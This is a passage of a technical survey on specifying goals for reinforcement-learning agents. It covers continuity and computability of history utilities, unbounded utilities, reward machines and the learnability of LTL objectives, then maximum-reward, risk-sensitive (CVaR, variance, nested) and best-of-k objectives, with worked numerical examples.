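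Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead. The death reading is also more general in one respect. It lets a designer assign any utility to each finite history, including a higher utility than any of its continuations, so it can represent a preference for stopping at the right moment, which no Choquet integral of this kind can do.

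### Why some utilities have no best policy

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent gets a single undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ when it first takes action 1 at step $t$. Taking action 1 for the first time at step 10 yields 0.9, and waiting until step 11 yields about 0.909. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

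Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility to be *continuous*. This means that a long enough beginning of any infinite history determines its utility to within any margin we choose. Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy this, since with $\gamma=0.9$ the rewards after step 100 change the return by less than 0.0003 in total. The utility in the example above is not continuous, because even after a million steps of waiting it can still be 0 or almost 1.

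To see why continuity guarantees an optimal policy, take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first action. Infinitely many of those must also agree on how to respond to each possible first percept. Repeating this argument for every later step defines a limit policy that makes the agreed choices. If the utility is continuous, the limit policy's value is the limit of the values in the sequence, so it is optimal. In the waiting example, where the utility is discontinuous, the limit policy never acts and its value drops to 0.

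A weaker condition also works for bounded utilities. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) that utilities should be *upper semicontinuous*, which allows a limit history to be better than the histories approaching it but not worse. Her example is an agent with utility 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. Pressing the button now is optimal, but at every step the agent can postpone the press and still get utility 1 by pressing later, and an agent that always postpones never presses it. This utility isn't upper semicontinuous, although one that rewards never pressing the button is. Her condition therefore excludes some sensible goals. The next section examines such goals and whether an agent can learn to achieve them.

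### What a computer can approximate

An optimal policy may exist even if no computer can find it. AIXI's probabilities are *lower semicomputable*, meaning a program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to them but can't compute how close the bounds are. The program runs all environment programs in parallel and adds the weight of each one that reproduces the given history.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the utility is non-negative, continuous and itself lower semicomputable. The highest value any policy can achieve is then lower semicomputable too. The Choquet integral assigns missing probability the utility of the worst continuation, so the estimate can only rise when a slow program produces another percept. If missing probability is instead interpreted as death, this can fail when stopping is better than the worst continuation, as it is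 with negative rewards, because learning that a run continues may lower the value.

Lower bounds are not enough to choose between two actions, because the action with the smaller bound may still have the higher value. Leike and Hutter therefore consider agents that accept a policy within some small $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For knowledge-seeking agents, as for AIXI, such policies are *limit computable*: a program can keep revising its answer until it is right, but no one can tell when that has happened. Wyeth and Hutter concede that their theorem doesn't directly improve on these approximations. Replacing rewards with a well-behaved utility seems to make the agent not much harder to compute than AIXI, but only because AIXI was already incomputable.

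### Unbounded utilities

Averaging over all computable environments can also make expected utility meaningless. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of steps before a bell first rings, or 0 if it never rings. A program of perhaps 100 bits can ring the bell after $10^{10^{10}}$ steps. Its weight is about $2^{-100}$, or $10^{-30}$, so it adds roughly $10^{10^{10}-30}$ to the expected utility of every policy, and longer programs can add far more.

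*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined under three assumptions. The first is that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on these probabilities. The second is that the agent's utility depends only on its percepts. The third is that a program can find percept sequences that guarantee a utility above any given level. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

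The proof uses the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs can output, which exceeds every computable function of $n$ infinitely often. For each program there is an environment that runs the program and then delivers at least as much utility as the number it outputs. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than a computable bound, and their utilities outgrow that bound, so infinitely many of them contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility. Experience doesn't help, because such environments can first reproduce everything the agent has observed.

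De Blanc considers four ways to avoid the problem: a bounded utility, a smaller class of environments, an uncomputable utility, or a utility that depends on more than percepts. He calls the first perhaps the simplest. With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility is bounded, so Wyeth and Hutter's condition also removes de Blanc's problem. The bell utility isn't continuous, because no finite stretch of silence determines whether its value will be 0 or enormous.

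### Caring about percepts or about the world

De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on percepts, which he calls perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than about family and friends themselves. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can also depend on actions, so they can penalize programming a delusion box, but they still assign the same utility to two worlds that produce the same history.

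Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) makes this objection to an earlier proposal that scored the full sequence of actions and observations. He instead defines utility over the agent's actions and the program that generates the world, so the utility function can distinguish a happy family from a convincing film of one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) had already defined utility over histories of world states, but as the designer's standard for evaluating an agent, which the agent itself need not represent.

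Kosoy shows how an agent might care about a kind of object without knowing which universe it is in. Her example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A *glider* is a small pattern of cells that travels across the grid. If the agent knows it lives in this grid, its utility can count the gliders in the region it can influence, with later gliders counting less.

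Kosoy extends this utility to every possible universe by representing a universe as an infinite sequence of bits and fixing a code that translates each sequence into a history of the grid, which may break the Game of Life's rules. The new utility is higher for histories in which many cells obey the rules and many gliders appear among those cells. The agent therefore looks for anything in its universe that the code translates into a Game of Life, and tries to produce gliders there. Kosoy suggests that human preferences have a similar form, with an innate model of people and their emotions in place of the grid.

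She argues that the choice of code matters only marginally, because switching codes has the same effect as changing the universes' probabilities by a bounded factor. The bound is about $2^K$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest translation between the two codes. But even a 20-bit translation allows a factor of about a million, enough to reverse many decisions.

Kosoy's construction also weakens time discounting. If we cut off the first $t$ steps of a universe, the rest is another universe in the mixture, with a weight that depends on how many bits it takes to describe $t$. Step one million has a short description, so even an agent that cares almost only about the beginnings of universes will care about what happens at that step. One commenter saw no strong reason to value a moment more because its position in time is easy to describe.

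Another commenter objected that gliders in our universe might exist only inside a computer running the Game of Life. The code would then have to recognize the simulated grid in the computer's physics, and defining that code would be most of the work. Hibbard's agent has the same difficulty with "John Smith", since it also needs a way to find him in a model it has yet to learn.

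## Temporal logic and reward machines

Kosoy's agent, which gets utility 1 if it ever presses a button, needs only one bit of memory to record whether it has done so. Many practical goals also depend on only a few facts about the past, such as which rooms a robot has already cleaned. Temporal logic is a language for stating such goals, and reward machines turn many of them into rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning can use.

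### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) comes from software verification, where engineers since Amir Pnueli's work in 1977 have used it to specify how a system should behave over time. A formula combines simple statements about the current state, such as "the robot is at the charger", using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators:

- X *a* (next): *a* is true at the next step.
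- G *a* (always): *a* is true now and at every later step.
- F *a* (eventually): *a* is true now or at some later step.
- *a* U *b* (until): *b* is true now or at some later step, and *a* is true at every step before that.

The first three tasks in the table are standard control problems that *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses as examples.

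| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright at all times | G up |
| Get a car to the goal | F goal |
| Swing a pendulum up and eventually keep it up for good | F G up |
| Keep returning to the charger, forever | G F charger |
| Stay out of the office until you have the coffee | ¬office U coffee |
| Stop one step after any alarm | G (¬alarm ∨ X stopped) |
| Visit A and B in either order | F A ∧ F B |
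| Visit A and later B | F (A ∧ X F B) |

The LTL objective ranks policies by the probability that their infinite history satisfies a formula. This probability is the expected value of a utility that is 1 if the history satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the ranking meets the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the best policy generally needs memory, and some formulas, including the courier's "visit A and B", cannot be expressed as a Markov reward on the original states.

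This score gives no partial credit. If one policy leaves the safe area with probability 0.01 at each step and another with probability 0.5, both will almost surely leave it eventually, so both score 0 on "always stay safe". Under F goal, arriving after ten steps counts the same as arriving after a million. A designer can add a deadline by repeating X, but the formula gets long. Yang and colleagues note that "*a* holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

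### A reward machine for visiting two places

An agent that learns from rewards needs a reward at each step, not a verdict on an infinite history. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed supplying it with a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that keeps track of the relevant part of the past. In its simple form, a reward machine consists of

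- a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state;
- an update rule $\delta(m,\sigma)$, which gives the next machine state from the current one, $m$, and the set $\sigma$ of events that have just occurred;
- a reward for each update.

In the general form, each update selects a whole reward function, which can depend on the environment's state and the agent's action. A separate *labelling function* $L$ determines which events have occurred. For a robot in a building, it might output the event A whenever the robot enters room A.

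For the goal of visiting both A and B, four machine states are enough:

| Machine state | On event A | On event B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither visited (start) | go to "only A", reward 0 | go to "only B", reward 0 |
| Only A visited | stay, reward 0 | go to "both", reward 1 |
| Only B visited | go to "both", reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| Both visited | the run is over | the run is over |

If neither event occurs, the machine state stays the same and the reward is 0.

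The agent then plans over pairs of an environment state $s$ and a machine state $m$. This is the *product construction*. When action $a$ takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$, the machine moves to the state its update rule prescribes, so the transition probabilities for pairs are

$$p\big((s',m')\mid (s,m),a\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } m'=\delta\big(m,L(s,a,s')\big)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

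The reward depends on the history, but it is Markov on pairs of environment state and machine state. The product of the environment and the machine is therefore an ordinary MDP, which any standard algorithm can solve. This construction is a form of state augmentation in which the machine specifies exactly what to record about the history.

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of three rooms, with A on the left and B on the right, and $\gamma=0.9$. In the middle room, the best move is right if the machine state is "only A", meaning the robot has visited only A, and left if it is "only B". The value is 1 in both cases. If the robot is in A and has visited only A, it has to return to the middle first, so the value is 0.9. At the start, going to either side is optimal and the value is 0.81.

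Reward machines can also express goals that are not all-or-nothing. A designer can give a reward of 1 for delivering ordinary coffee and 1000 for good coffee, or end the run without a reward if the robot breaks a decoration on the way. However, the machine tracks progress correctly only if the labels are correct. If the detector for B has a false alarm in 1 percent of steps, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63 percent. After a false alarm, the machine records B as visited for the rest of the run.

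### How many machine states a goal needs

If the agent must visit $k$ places in a fixed order, the machine only has to record how many the agent has reached, which takes $k+1$ states. If any order is allowed, the machine has to record the set of places visited, which takes $2^k$ states. For ten places, that means 11 states versus 1024, and in an environment with 100 states, the product has 1100 pairs versus 102,400. The two LTL formulas are about equally long, so a formula's length is a poor guide to how much computation planning for it takes.

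Any machine for this task needs at least 1024 states, because it must have a different state for each set of visited places. If A and B are two different sets, one of them, say A, contains a place that the other lacks. Visiting every place missing from A then completes the task from A but not from B. Planning is hard in any case, since finding the quickest way to visit all the places includes the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

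Toro Icarte and colleagues give much smaller examples. A robot that repeatedly patrols four places in order needs four machine states, because the machine returns to its starting state after the fourth place. Fetching coffee and mail in either order and then delivering both needs five states, one for each combination of items the robot may be carrying (neither, coffee, mail or both) and one for the completed delivery.

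A finite machine also can't count without limit. It can reward an agent for visiting A exactly three times, but not for visiting A as often as B if the number of visits has no cap. In general, a reward machine can base its rewards only on differences between histories that finitely many regular expressions can describe. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest using external memory for goals that a reward machine can't express, but leave this to future work.

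If the agent knows the machine, it needs less experience to learn a policy. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the agent uses each real move to update its estimates for every machine state. For example, a robot that wanders into the office without coffee gets no reward, but it can work out what reward it would have received if it had been carrying coffee, so it learns the way to the office before it has found the coffee. With a table of values, this method converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. But it needs more computation per move, since a machine with a thousand states requires a thousand updates.

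The same paper describes a hierarchical method that splits the task into stages and learns to finish each stage as fast as possible. It often finds good policies quickly, but it can settle on a bad one. For example, a robot may fetch coffee from the nearest machine even if using another machine would make the total trip to the office shorter.

### Why "always" is hard to learn

The product construction works well if the agent can complete or fail the task in finite time. A goal such as "keep returning to the charger forever" has no final step at which to give the reward. An automaton can still represent this goal, but it needs a different criterion for success, such as visiting a certain automaton state infinitely often. We can't tell from any finite part of a run whether the agent has met this criterion.

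Yang and colleagues prove that such goals are also hard to learn. In a version of their example, an agent is in a safe room with two buttons and has to press one at every step. A press nearly always does nothing, but with a small probability $p$, one button sends the agent to a permanent shelter and the other drops it into a pit. The agent doesn't know which button is which, and its goal is never to enter the pit.

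An agent that always presses the right button achieves this goal with probability 1, and one that always presses the wrong button achieves it with probability 0. This holds however small $p$ is, because the agent keeps pressing until it leaves the room. If two worlds differ only in which button is the right one, the agent's observations are the same in both until something happens. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two worlds add up to 1, so no policy can come close to certain success in both.

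The probability of seeing anything happen in $N$ presses is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p=10^{-9}$, even a million presses give only a 0.1 percent chance. To find a nearly optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both worlds, the agent needs

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta=0.05$, this is 230 samples for $p=0.01$ and about 2.3 million for $p=10^{-6}$. Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no fixed number of samples is enough.

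Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a danger that is too rare to detect also has little effect on the return. Suppose the agent receives 1 for every safe step, with $\gamma=0.99$. The correct button then has value 100, and for $p=10^{-6}$ the wrong one has value 99.99, so an agent that can't tell them apart loses almost nothing. Under "always", the same mistake reduces the probability of success from 1 to 0.

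The general theorem uses a standard criterion called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. For any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the agent must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. It must do this in every environment of a given size, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a history satisfies it. "Safe for the next 1000 steps" is finitary, while "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

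To prove that no non-finitary formula is learnable, they first show that each one has a history that loops forever, where the agent can still reverse the verdict after any number of loops. For "always safe", this is the history that stays safe forever, since one unsafe step at any time reverses the verdict. They then build two environments around the loop, with a rare exit that serves the same purpose as the buttons. The result holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without having to travel there. For finitary formulas, they construct a product with a known deadline and get the guarantee from an existing algorithm for tasks with deadlines.

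The team also ran several existing LTL algorithms on the two-world example and a second environment. In the two-world example, they lowered $p$ in steps from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed for a 90 percent chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. The number rose steeply as $p$ fell, and results from the other algorithms and the second environment led to the same conclusion.

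The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so extra knowledge about the environment can get around it. For example, if the designer knows a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities, the agent can work out how long it must look for rare events. Another algorithm returns the best guarantee it can find within a time budget, but in the worst case its error bound is 1, which is uninformative.

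### What discounted substitutes give up

Researchers can also change the goal. In *geometric LTL*, which Michael Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator applies only for a random number of steps. If an operator has a 1 percent chance of expiring at each step, "always safe" means roughly "safe for a random period averaging 100 steps".

This can reverse the choice between two plans, as the author's own example shows. An agent can stay in a room with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step, or cross a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing and be safe forever if it holds.

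| Plan | Probability of "always safe" | Approximate probability with 1 percent expiry per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Cross the bridge | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The original formula favours the bridge, while the substitute favours staying in the room. Staying is safer for any run shorter than about 10,000 steps, so the substitute is a mistake only if the system has to operate for longer than that. For most machines, a long but finite deadline is probably closer to what the designer wants than "forever".

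Other substitutes have a parameter, such as a discount factor, and match the original formula more closely as that parameter approaches a limit. For some of them, a value close enough to the limit gives a policy that is optimal for the original formula, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Yang and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents can learn these substitutes with PAC guarantees if the parameter is fixed.

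### Learning the environment only once

An agent that treats every pair in the product as a separate state wastes experience. A robot that has learned how a corridor works while fetching coffee has to learn it again while fetching mail, although the corridor hasn't changed. *QR-Max*, an algorithm from Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, avoids this by splitting the transition probabilities into two factors:

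$$p(s',m'\mid s,m,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(m'\mid m,s')$$

The agent estimates the first factor from all its experience, whatever the machine state was at the time. QR-Max is based on an older algorithm, R-Max, which assumes that anything the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore explores until it has tried everything relevant or found that what remains isn't worth reaching.

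If R-Max runs directly on the product, it may need $n$ trials for each combination of state, machine state and action. QR-Max needs $n$ trials for each state and action, plus one observation for each machine state and next state, because the machine is deterministic. Trapasso and colleagues set $n=39$ in their experiments. With 100 environment states, four actions and the 1024-state machine for ten places, the upper limit on trials falls from about 16 million to 118,000. However, the agent still has to compute values for every pair of environment state and machine state, so a large machine still requires a lot of computation.

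Trapasso and colleagues tested QR-Max in grid worlds with random movement errors. The table shows how many steps the agent took, averaged over ten runs, before a statistical test could no longer distinguish its policy from an optimal one. QRM, the 2018 algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues, is given the reward machine.

| Environment | R-Max | QRM | QR-Max | QR-Max, machine known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
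| 10 × 10 grid, three errands in order | 49,759 | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| 12 × 9 office with obstacles | 272,080 | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| 15 × 15 maze, two coffee machines | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

In the maze, one coffee machine gives a reward of 1000 and a nearer one gives 1, and QRM spent most of its time stuck on the nearer one. Trapasso and colleagues claim an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude over earlier methods, including R-Max. The version of QR-Max that is given the reward machine did improve on R-Max by that much, needing 12 to 87 times fewer steps, while standard QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer.

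QR-Max has a PAC guarantee, which is consistent with the theorem about LTL because the algorithm maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. QR-Max requires that the agent observe both the environment's state and the machine's current state, and that only the reward depend on the past. It doesn't need to be given the machine's update rule in advance.

### When nobody supplies the machine

A designer can write a goal in another formal language and translate it into a reward machine automatically, or let an algorithm infer the machine from recorded runs. Inference is difficult because a few runs fit many machines. Suppose the courier's run AB earned a reward and AA did not. The goal could be "visit B", "visit A and then B" or "visit both", and an algorithm that prefers small machines would choose "visit B". A failed run BB would rule out "visit B", and a successful run BA would rule out "visit A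 and then B". *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) covers the harder case in which some labels are wrong.

The agent could also do without a machine and treat its whole history as the state. Wang and Li (2025) prove in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* that history-dependent processes and MDPs are equivalent in this sense. But this conversion doesn't compress the history, and they note that no widely accepted and highly effective algorithm exists for history-dependent problems in general.

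Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn what to remember. Its memory has a fixed, finite number of states. At each step, one neural network chooses the next memory state $m_t$ from the previous one, the previous action and the new observation $o_t$, and another chooses the action $a_t$ from $m_t$. Both choices are random, so the algorithm can adjust their probabilities in the same way. The gradient of the expected return $J$ for runs of $H$ steps is

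$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\,\big(\nabla\log \nu(m_t\mid m_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)+\nabla\log\phi(a_t\mid m_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $R_{t:H}$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ on, $\nu$ is the memory rule and $\phi$ is the action rule. After a run, the algorithm raises the probability of memory updates and actions that preceded high rewards. Earlier methods often trained the memory to predict future observations, which can require remembering much that is irrelevant to the reward.

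This approach assumes much less than QR-Max. Observations and rewards can both depend on the entire history, and nobody has to define events or a machine. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Over $K$ training runs, the average squared size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so the algorithm approaches points where small changes to the policy no longer help, though the policy may still be poor. The bound grows roughly with $H^{3.5}$, so doubling the length of a run requires 128 times as many runs to keep the same bound.

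The courier example shows how weak this guarantee is (the calculation is the author's own). Suppose the courier chooses every trip and every memory update by a fair coin flip. It then visits both places half the time. Learning to remember the first trip doesn't help while the second trip ignores the memory, and learning to use the memory doesn't help while it contains no information about the first trip. The gradient is exactly zero, although a perfect policy exists. Random variation in training would probably push the courier away from this point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would then reach the perfect policy.

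Kar and colleagues compared their algorithm with two prediction-based methods on five tasks, using ten runs of a million steps per task. In one task, the agent has to balance a pole while observing only velocities. In another, it treats patients whose accumulated drug toxicity and resistance it can't see. Based on the best policy from each run, the new algorithm had the highest median score on all five tasks, though its results fluctuated more during training on some of them. The agent needs memory in these tasks because it can't observe everything about the environment, so the experiments don't test whether the algorithm can learn to track progress on a goal such as visiting ten places in any order, which requires a machine with at least 1024 states.

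## Combining rewards by extremes, risk measures and best of several tries

A designer can keep an ordinary reward at every step and change only how the rewards combine. Many of the resulting goals still require memory, but the agent usually has to remember only one or two numbers instead of a set of events.

### The best single reward

Someone searching for a new drug cares about the best molecule the search finds, not the total score of all the molecules it tries. For such cases, *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) proposes maximizing the expected highest reward along a history.

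The right choice then depends on the highest reward so far. Suppose an agent can take a sure 6 or a gamble with a 50% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. If it has earned nothing yet, the gamble is worth 5, so the sure 6 is better. If it has already earned a 5, it keeps that 5 even if it loses the gamble, so the gamble is worth 7.5 and beats the sure 6. Adding the highest reward so far to the state solves the problem. Without discounting, this maximum takes no more values than there are different rewards, so tracking it enlarges the state space far less than an arbitrary utility over histories would.

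An agent that wants its worst moment to be as mild as possible needs to track the lowest reward so far instead. Both goals ignore much of what happens in a run. For example, once a run contains a reward of −5, any number of −4s makes no difference to the second agent.

Gottipati and colleagues replaced the sum in the Bellman equation with a maximum, without keeping a record of the highest reward so far. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows that this can rank policies in the wrong order when outcomes depend on chance. In its example, every run begins with a reward of 6. One policy then gets 12 or 0 with equal probability, and another gets 9 or 7 with equal probability. The expected highest reward is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second. The modified equation averages the later reward before comparing it with the 6, so it computes max(6, 6) = 6 for the first policy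 and max(6, 8) = 8 for the second, which reverses the order.

Their own equation carries a record $y$ of the highest reward so far. For a fixed policy,

$$v(s,y)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(y',\,v(s',y')\big)\big],\qquad y'=\frac{\max(r,y)}{\gamma}$$

The division by $\gamma$ accounts for later rewards counting less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a record of 6 becomes 6.67 one step later, and a new reward has to exceed that to improve the score. The equation has a unique solution, and repeated updates converge to it as they do for summed reward.

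Veviurko and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that has to push or slide a puck to a target, with a reward based on the puck's distance from the target. A standard algorithm failed completely on both tasks but learned them when the maximum reward replaced the sum. In a maze where some of the agent's moves were random, the version with a record also succeeded, while the version without one was highly inconsistent. The maximum probably works better than the sum partly because an agent that adds up rewards can keep collecting them at a mediocre spot, whereas an agent that has recorded the reward there gains nothing more by staying. These tasks suit the method because success means reaching one good state.

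### Concave utility of the return

An agent can also add up its rewards as usual and then apply a function $U$ to the return $G$. If $U$ is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds less than the one before, the agent avoids risk. Skalse and Abate compare a reliable 5 with an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5, but if $U$ is the square root, the sure 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Three common choices are

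$$U(G)=1-e^{-\alpha G},\qquad U(G)=\frac{G^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha},\qquad U(G)=G-\alpha G^2$$

with $\alpha>0$. The second becomes $\ln G$ at $\alpha=1$, and the third makes sense only for returns below $1/(2\alpha)$, where it stops rising.

Since $U(G)$ is a history utility, maximizing its expected value satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the agent usually has to remember its return so far. If $U$ is the square root and the agent has already earned 100, the gamble above scores 10.27 and the sure 5 scores 10.25, so the agent should now gamble.

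Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express such a goal. Suppose two Markov rewards have the same fixed discount of at least 0.5, and their returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ rank all infinite histories in the same order. Then $G_1=b\,G_2+a$ for some constants $a$ and $b>0$. A Markov reward therefore can't express any increasing function of the return that isn't a straight line, including all three above. Informally, a step is worth the same under a Markov reward whatever came before, but under a concave utility it must be worth less when the return is already high.

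The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment rules out. There can be exceptions in particular environments, such as the tree-shaped environments from the discussion of memory. Skalse and Abate set these aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would no longer have the same effect in other environments. They don't know whether the condition on the discount is necessary.

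The fixed discount matters more than it may seem, as the following calculation by the author shows. For a plain total of non-negative rewards, split the total into the first reward $r$ and the rest, $G'$. Then

$$1-e^{-\alpha(r+G')}=\big(1-e^{-\alpha r}\big)+e^{-\alpha r}\big(1-e^{-\alpha G'}\big)$$

This is the equation from the Markov Reward Theorem, with reward $1-e^{-\alpha r}$ and discount $e^{-\alpha r}$. So if the discount may vary from step to step, exponential utility of an undiscounted total is a Markov reward, and the agent needs no memory. The other two functions don't split in this way.

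### Variance and the worst share of outcomes

A more direct way to discourage risk is to subtract a penalty for variance and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent can add 0 or 1 to a random first reward of 0 or 1. If both first rewards are equally likely, its four deterministic policies score as follows.

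| Second reward | Mean | Variance | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Always taking 1 scores $1.5-\lambda/4$, which is below 1 when $\lambda$ exceeds 2. The best policy is then to offset the first draw. Choosing at random without looking at the first draw is worse than always taking 1, because it lowers the mean and adds variance.

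Bowling and colleagues attribute the need for memory to a violation of Temporal γ-Indifference and recommend state augmentation. Augmentation makes the best policy available, but it can't turn the whole ranking into an expected utility. With $\lambda=1$, an even chance of 3 or 0 scores $1.5-2.25=-0.75$, less than a sure 0, so the agent would turn down a gamble that can't lose it anything. A utility over histories could produce that choice only by ranking 3 below 0, but the agent prefers a sure 3 to a sure 0.

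*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) avoids this fault. At level $\alpha$, it is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose the return is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The worst fifth of outcomes then consists half of zeros and half of tens, so CVaR at level 0.2 is 5. At level 1 it equals the mean, and as the level shrinks it approaches the worst case. Improving an outcome never lowers it, so an agent that maximizes it has no reason to refuse the free ticket. An equivalent formula is

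$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_c\Big\{c-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The agent can also use this formula to plan. For a fixed threshold $c$, it only has to minimize its expected shortfall below $c$, which is an ordinary expected utility of the return. It can do this with the Bellman equation if the state includes the return so far. The agent repeats the calculation for different thresholds and keeps the best result.

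### Plans that an agent abandons halfway

Risk measures can cause *time inconsistency*, in which an agent makes a plan and then wants to break it even though it has learned nothing unexpected. For example, suppose an agent maximizes CVaR at level 0.5. It flips a fair coin and gets a return of 20 on heads. On tails, it chooses between a sure 4 and a second coin flip for 10 or 0.

Before the first flip, the worst half of outcomes is the tails half. Within that half, the second flip averages 5 and the sure option gives 4, so the agent plans to flip. Once tails has come up, the worst half of the remaining outcomes gives 0 for the second flip and 4 for the sure option, so an agent that reevaluates at this point takes the 4. The variance penalty causes the same problem. After a first draw of 1, nothing random is left, so the agent has no reason to take the planned 0 instead of another 1.

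An agent that maximizes an expected history utility doesn't have this problem if it keeps scoring the whole history. What would have happened on heads adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options, so it can't affect the choice. In the example from Veviurko and colleagues, the policy that yields 9 or 7 looks better from the middle of the run only if the agent forgets the 6 it has already received. With CVaR, remembering all past events isn't enough, because the original plan depended on what could have happened on heads. The agent can keep to the plan by also remembering its threshold. With $c=10$, the sure 4 falls short of the threshold by 6 and the second flip falls short by 5 on average, so the agent flips.

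Another solution is to change what the agent measures. A *recursive* or *nested* risk measure applies a one-step measure $\rho$ again at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \rho\big[R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

With the plain average as $\rho$, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. With CVaR at level 0.5, tails is worth 4 because the agent would take the sure option. The start is also worth 4, the worse of 20 and 4. The agent never has a reason to revise its plan and needs no memory beyond the state.

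The drawback is that the nested value can be very different from the risk of the whole return. Suppose an agent sees ten fair coin flips one at a time, each paying 1 or 0. The average total over the worst half of outcomes is 3.77, but the nested measure takes the worse result of every flip and gives 0. If the agent learned all ten results in a single step, the nested measure would also give 3.77. The nested value therefore depends on when the agent learns the outcome, even if the probabilities of the totals stay the same.

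David Kreps and Evan Porteus studied preferences of this kind in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). In their recursion, today's value is a possibly nonlinear function of today's payoff and tomorrow's expected value. A person with such preferences can care about learning a result sooner or later even when they can't use the information. That may be reasonable for a person, but a designer who wants to limit the risk of a robot's total losses usually doesn't care when the robot learns about them. A nested measure makes planning easier for that designer, but it replaces the risk of total losses with a different objective.

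### Best of several tries

Best-of-$k$ objectives look at the other end of the distribution. A programmer may ask a language model for ten programs, run tests on each, and use one that passes. The relevant measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, this is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When attempts earn graded scores instead of passing or failing, the corresponding measure is *max@k*, the expected highest score among $k$ attempts.

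Allowing more attempts can change which of two policies scores higher. A policy with a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a lower mean than one that always solves the same half of the problems and never the other half. With two attempts per problem, the first policy solves 51 percent of the problems on average, against 50 percent for the second, and with ten it solves 97 percent. If we treat all $k$ attempts as one long history, max@k is an ordinary history utility. It is a sensible goal if failed attempts do no harm and something can reliably pick out the best attempt, as in proof search but not in robotic surgery.

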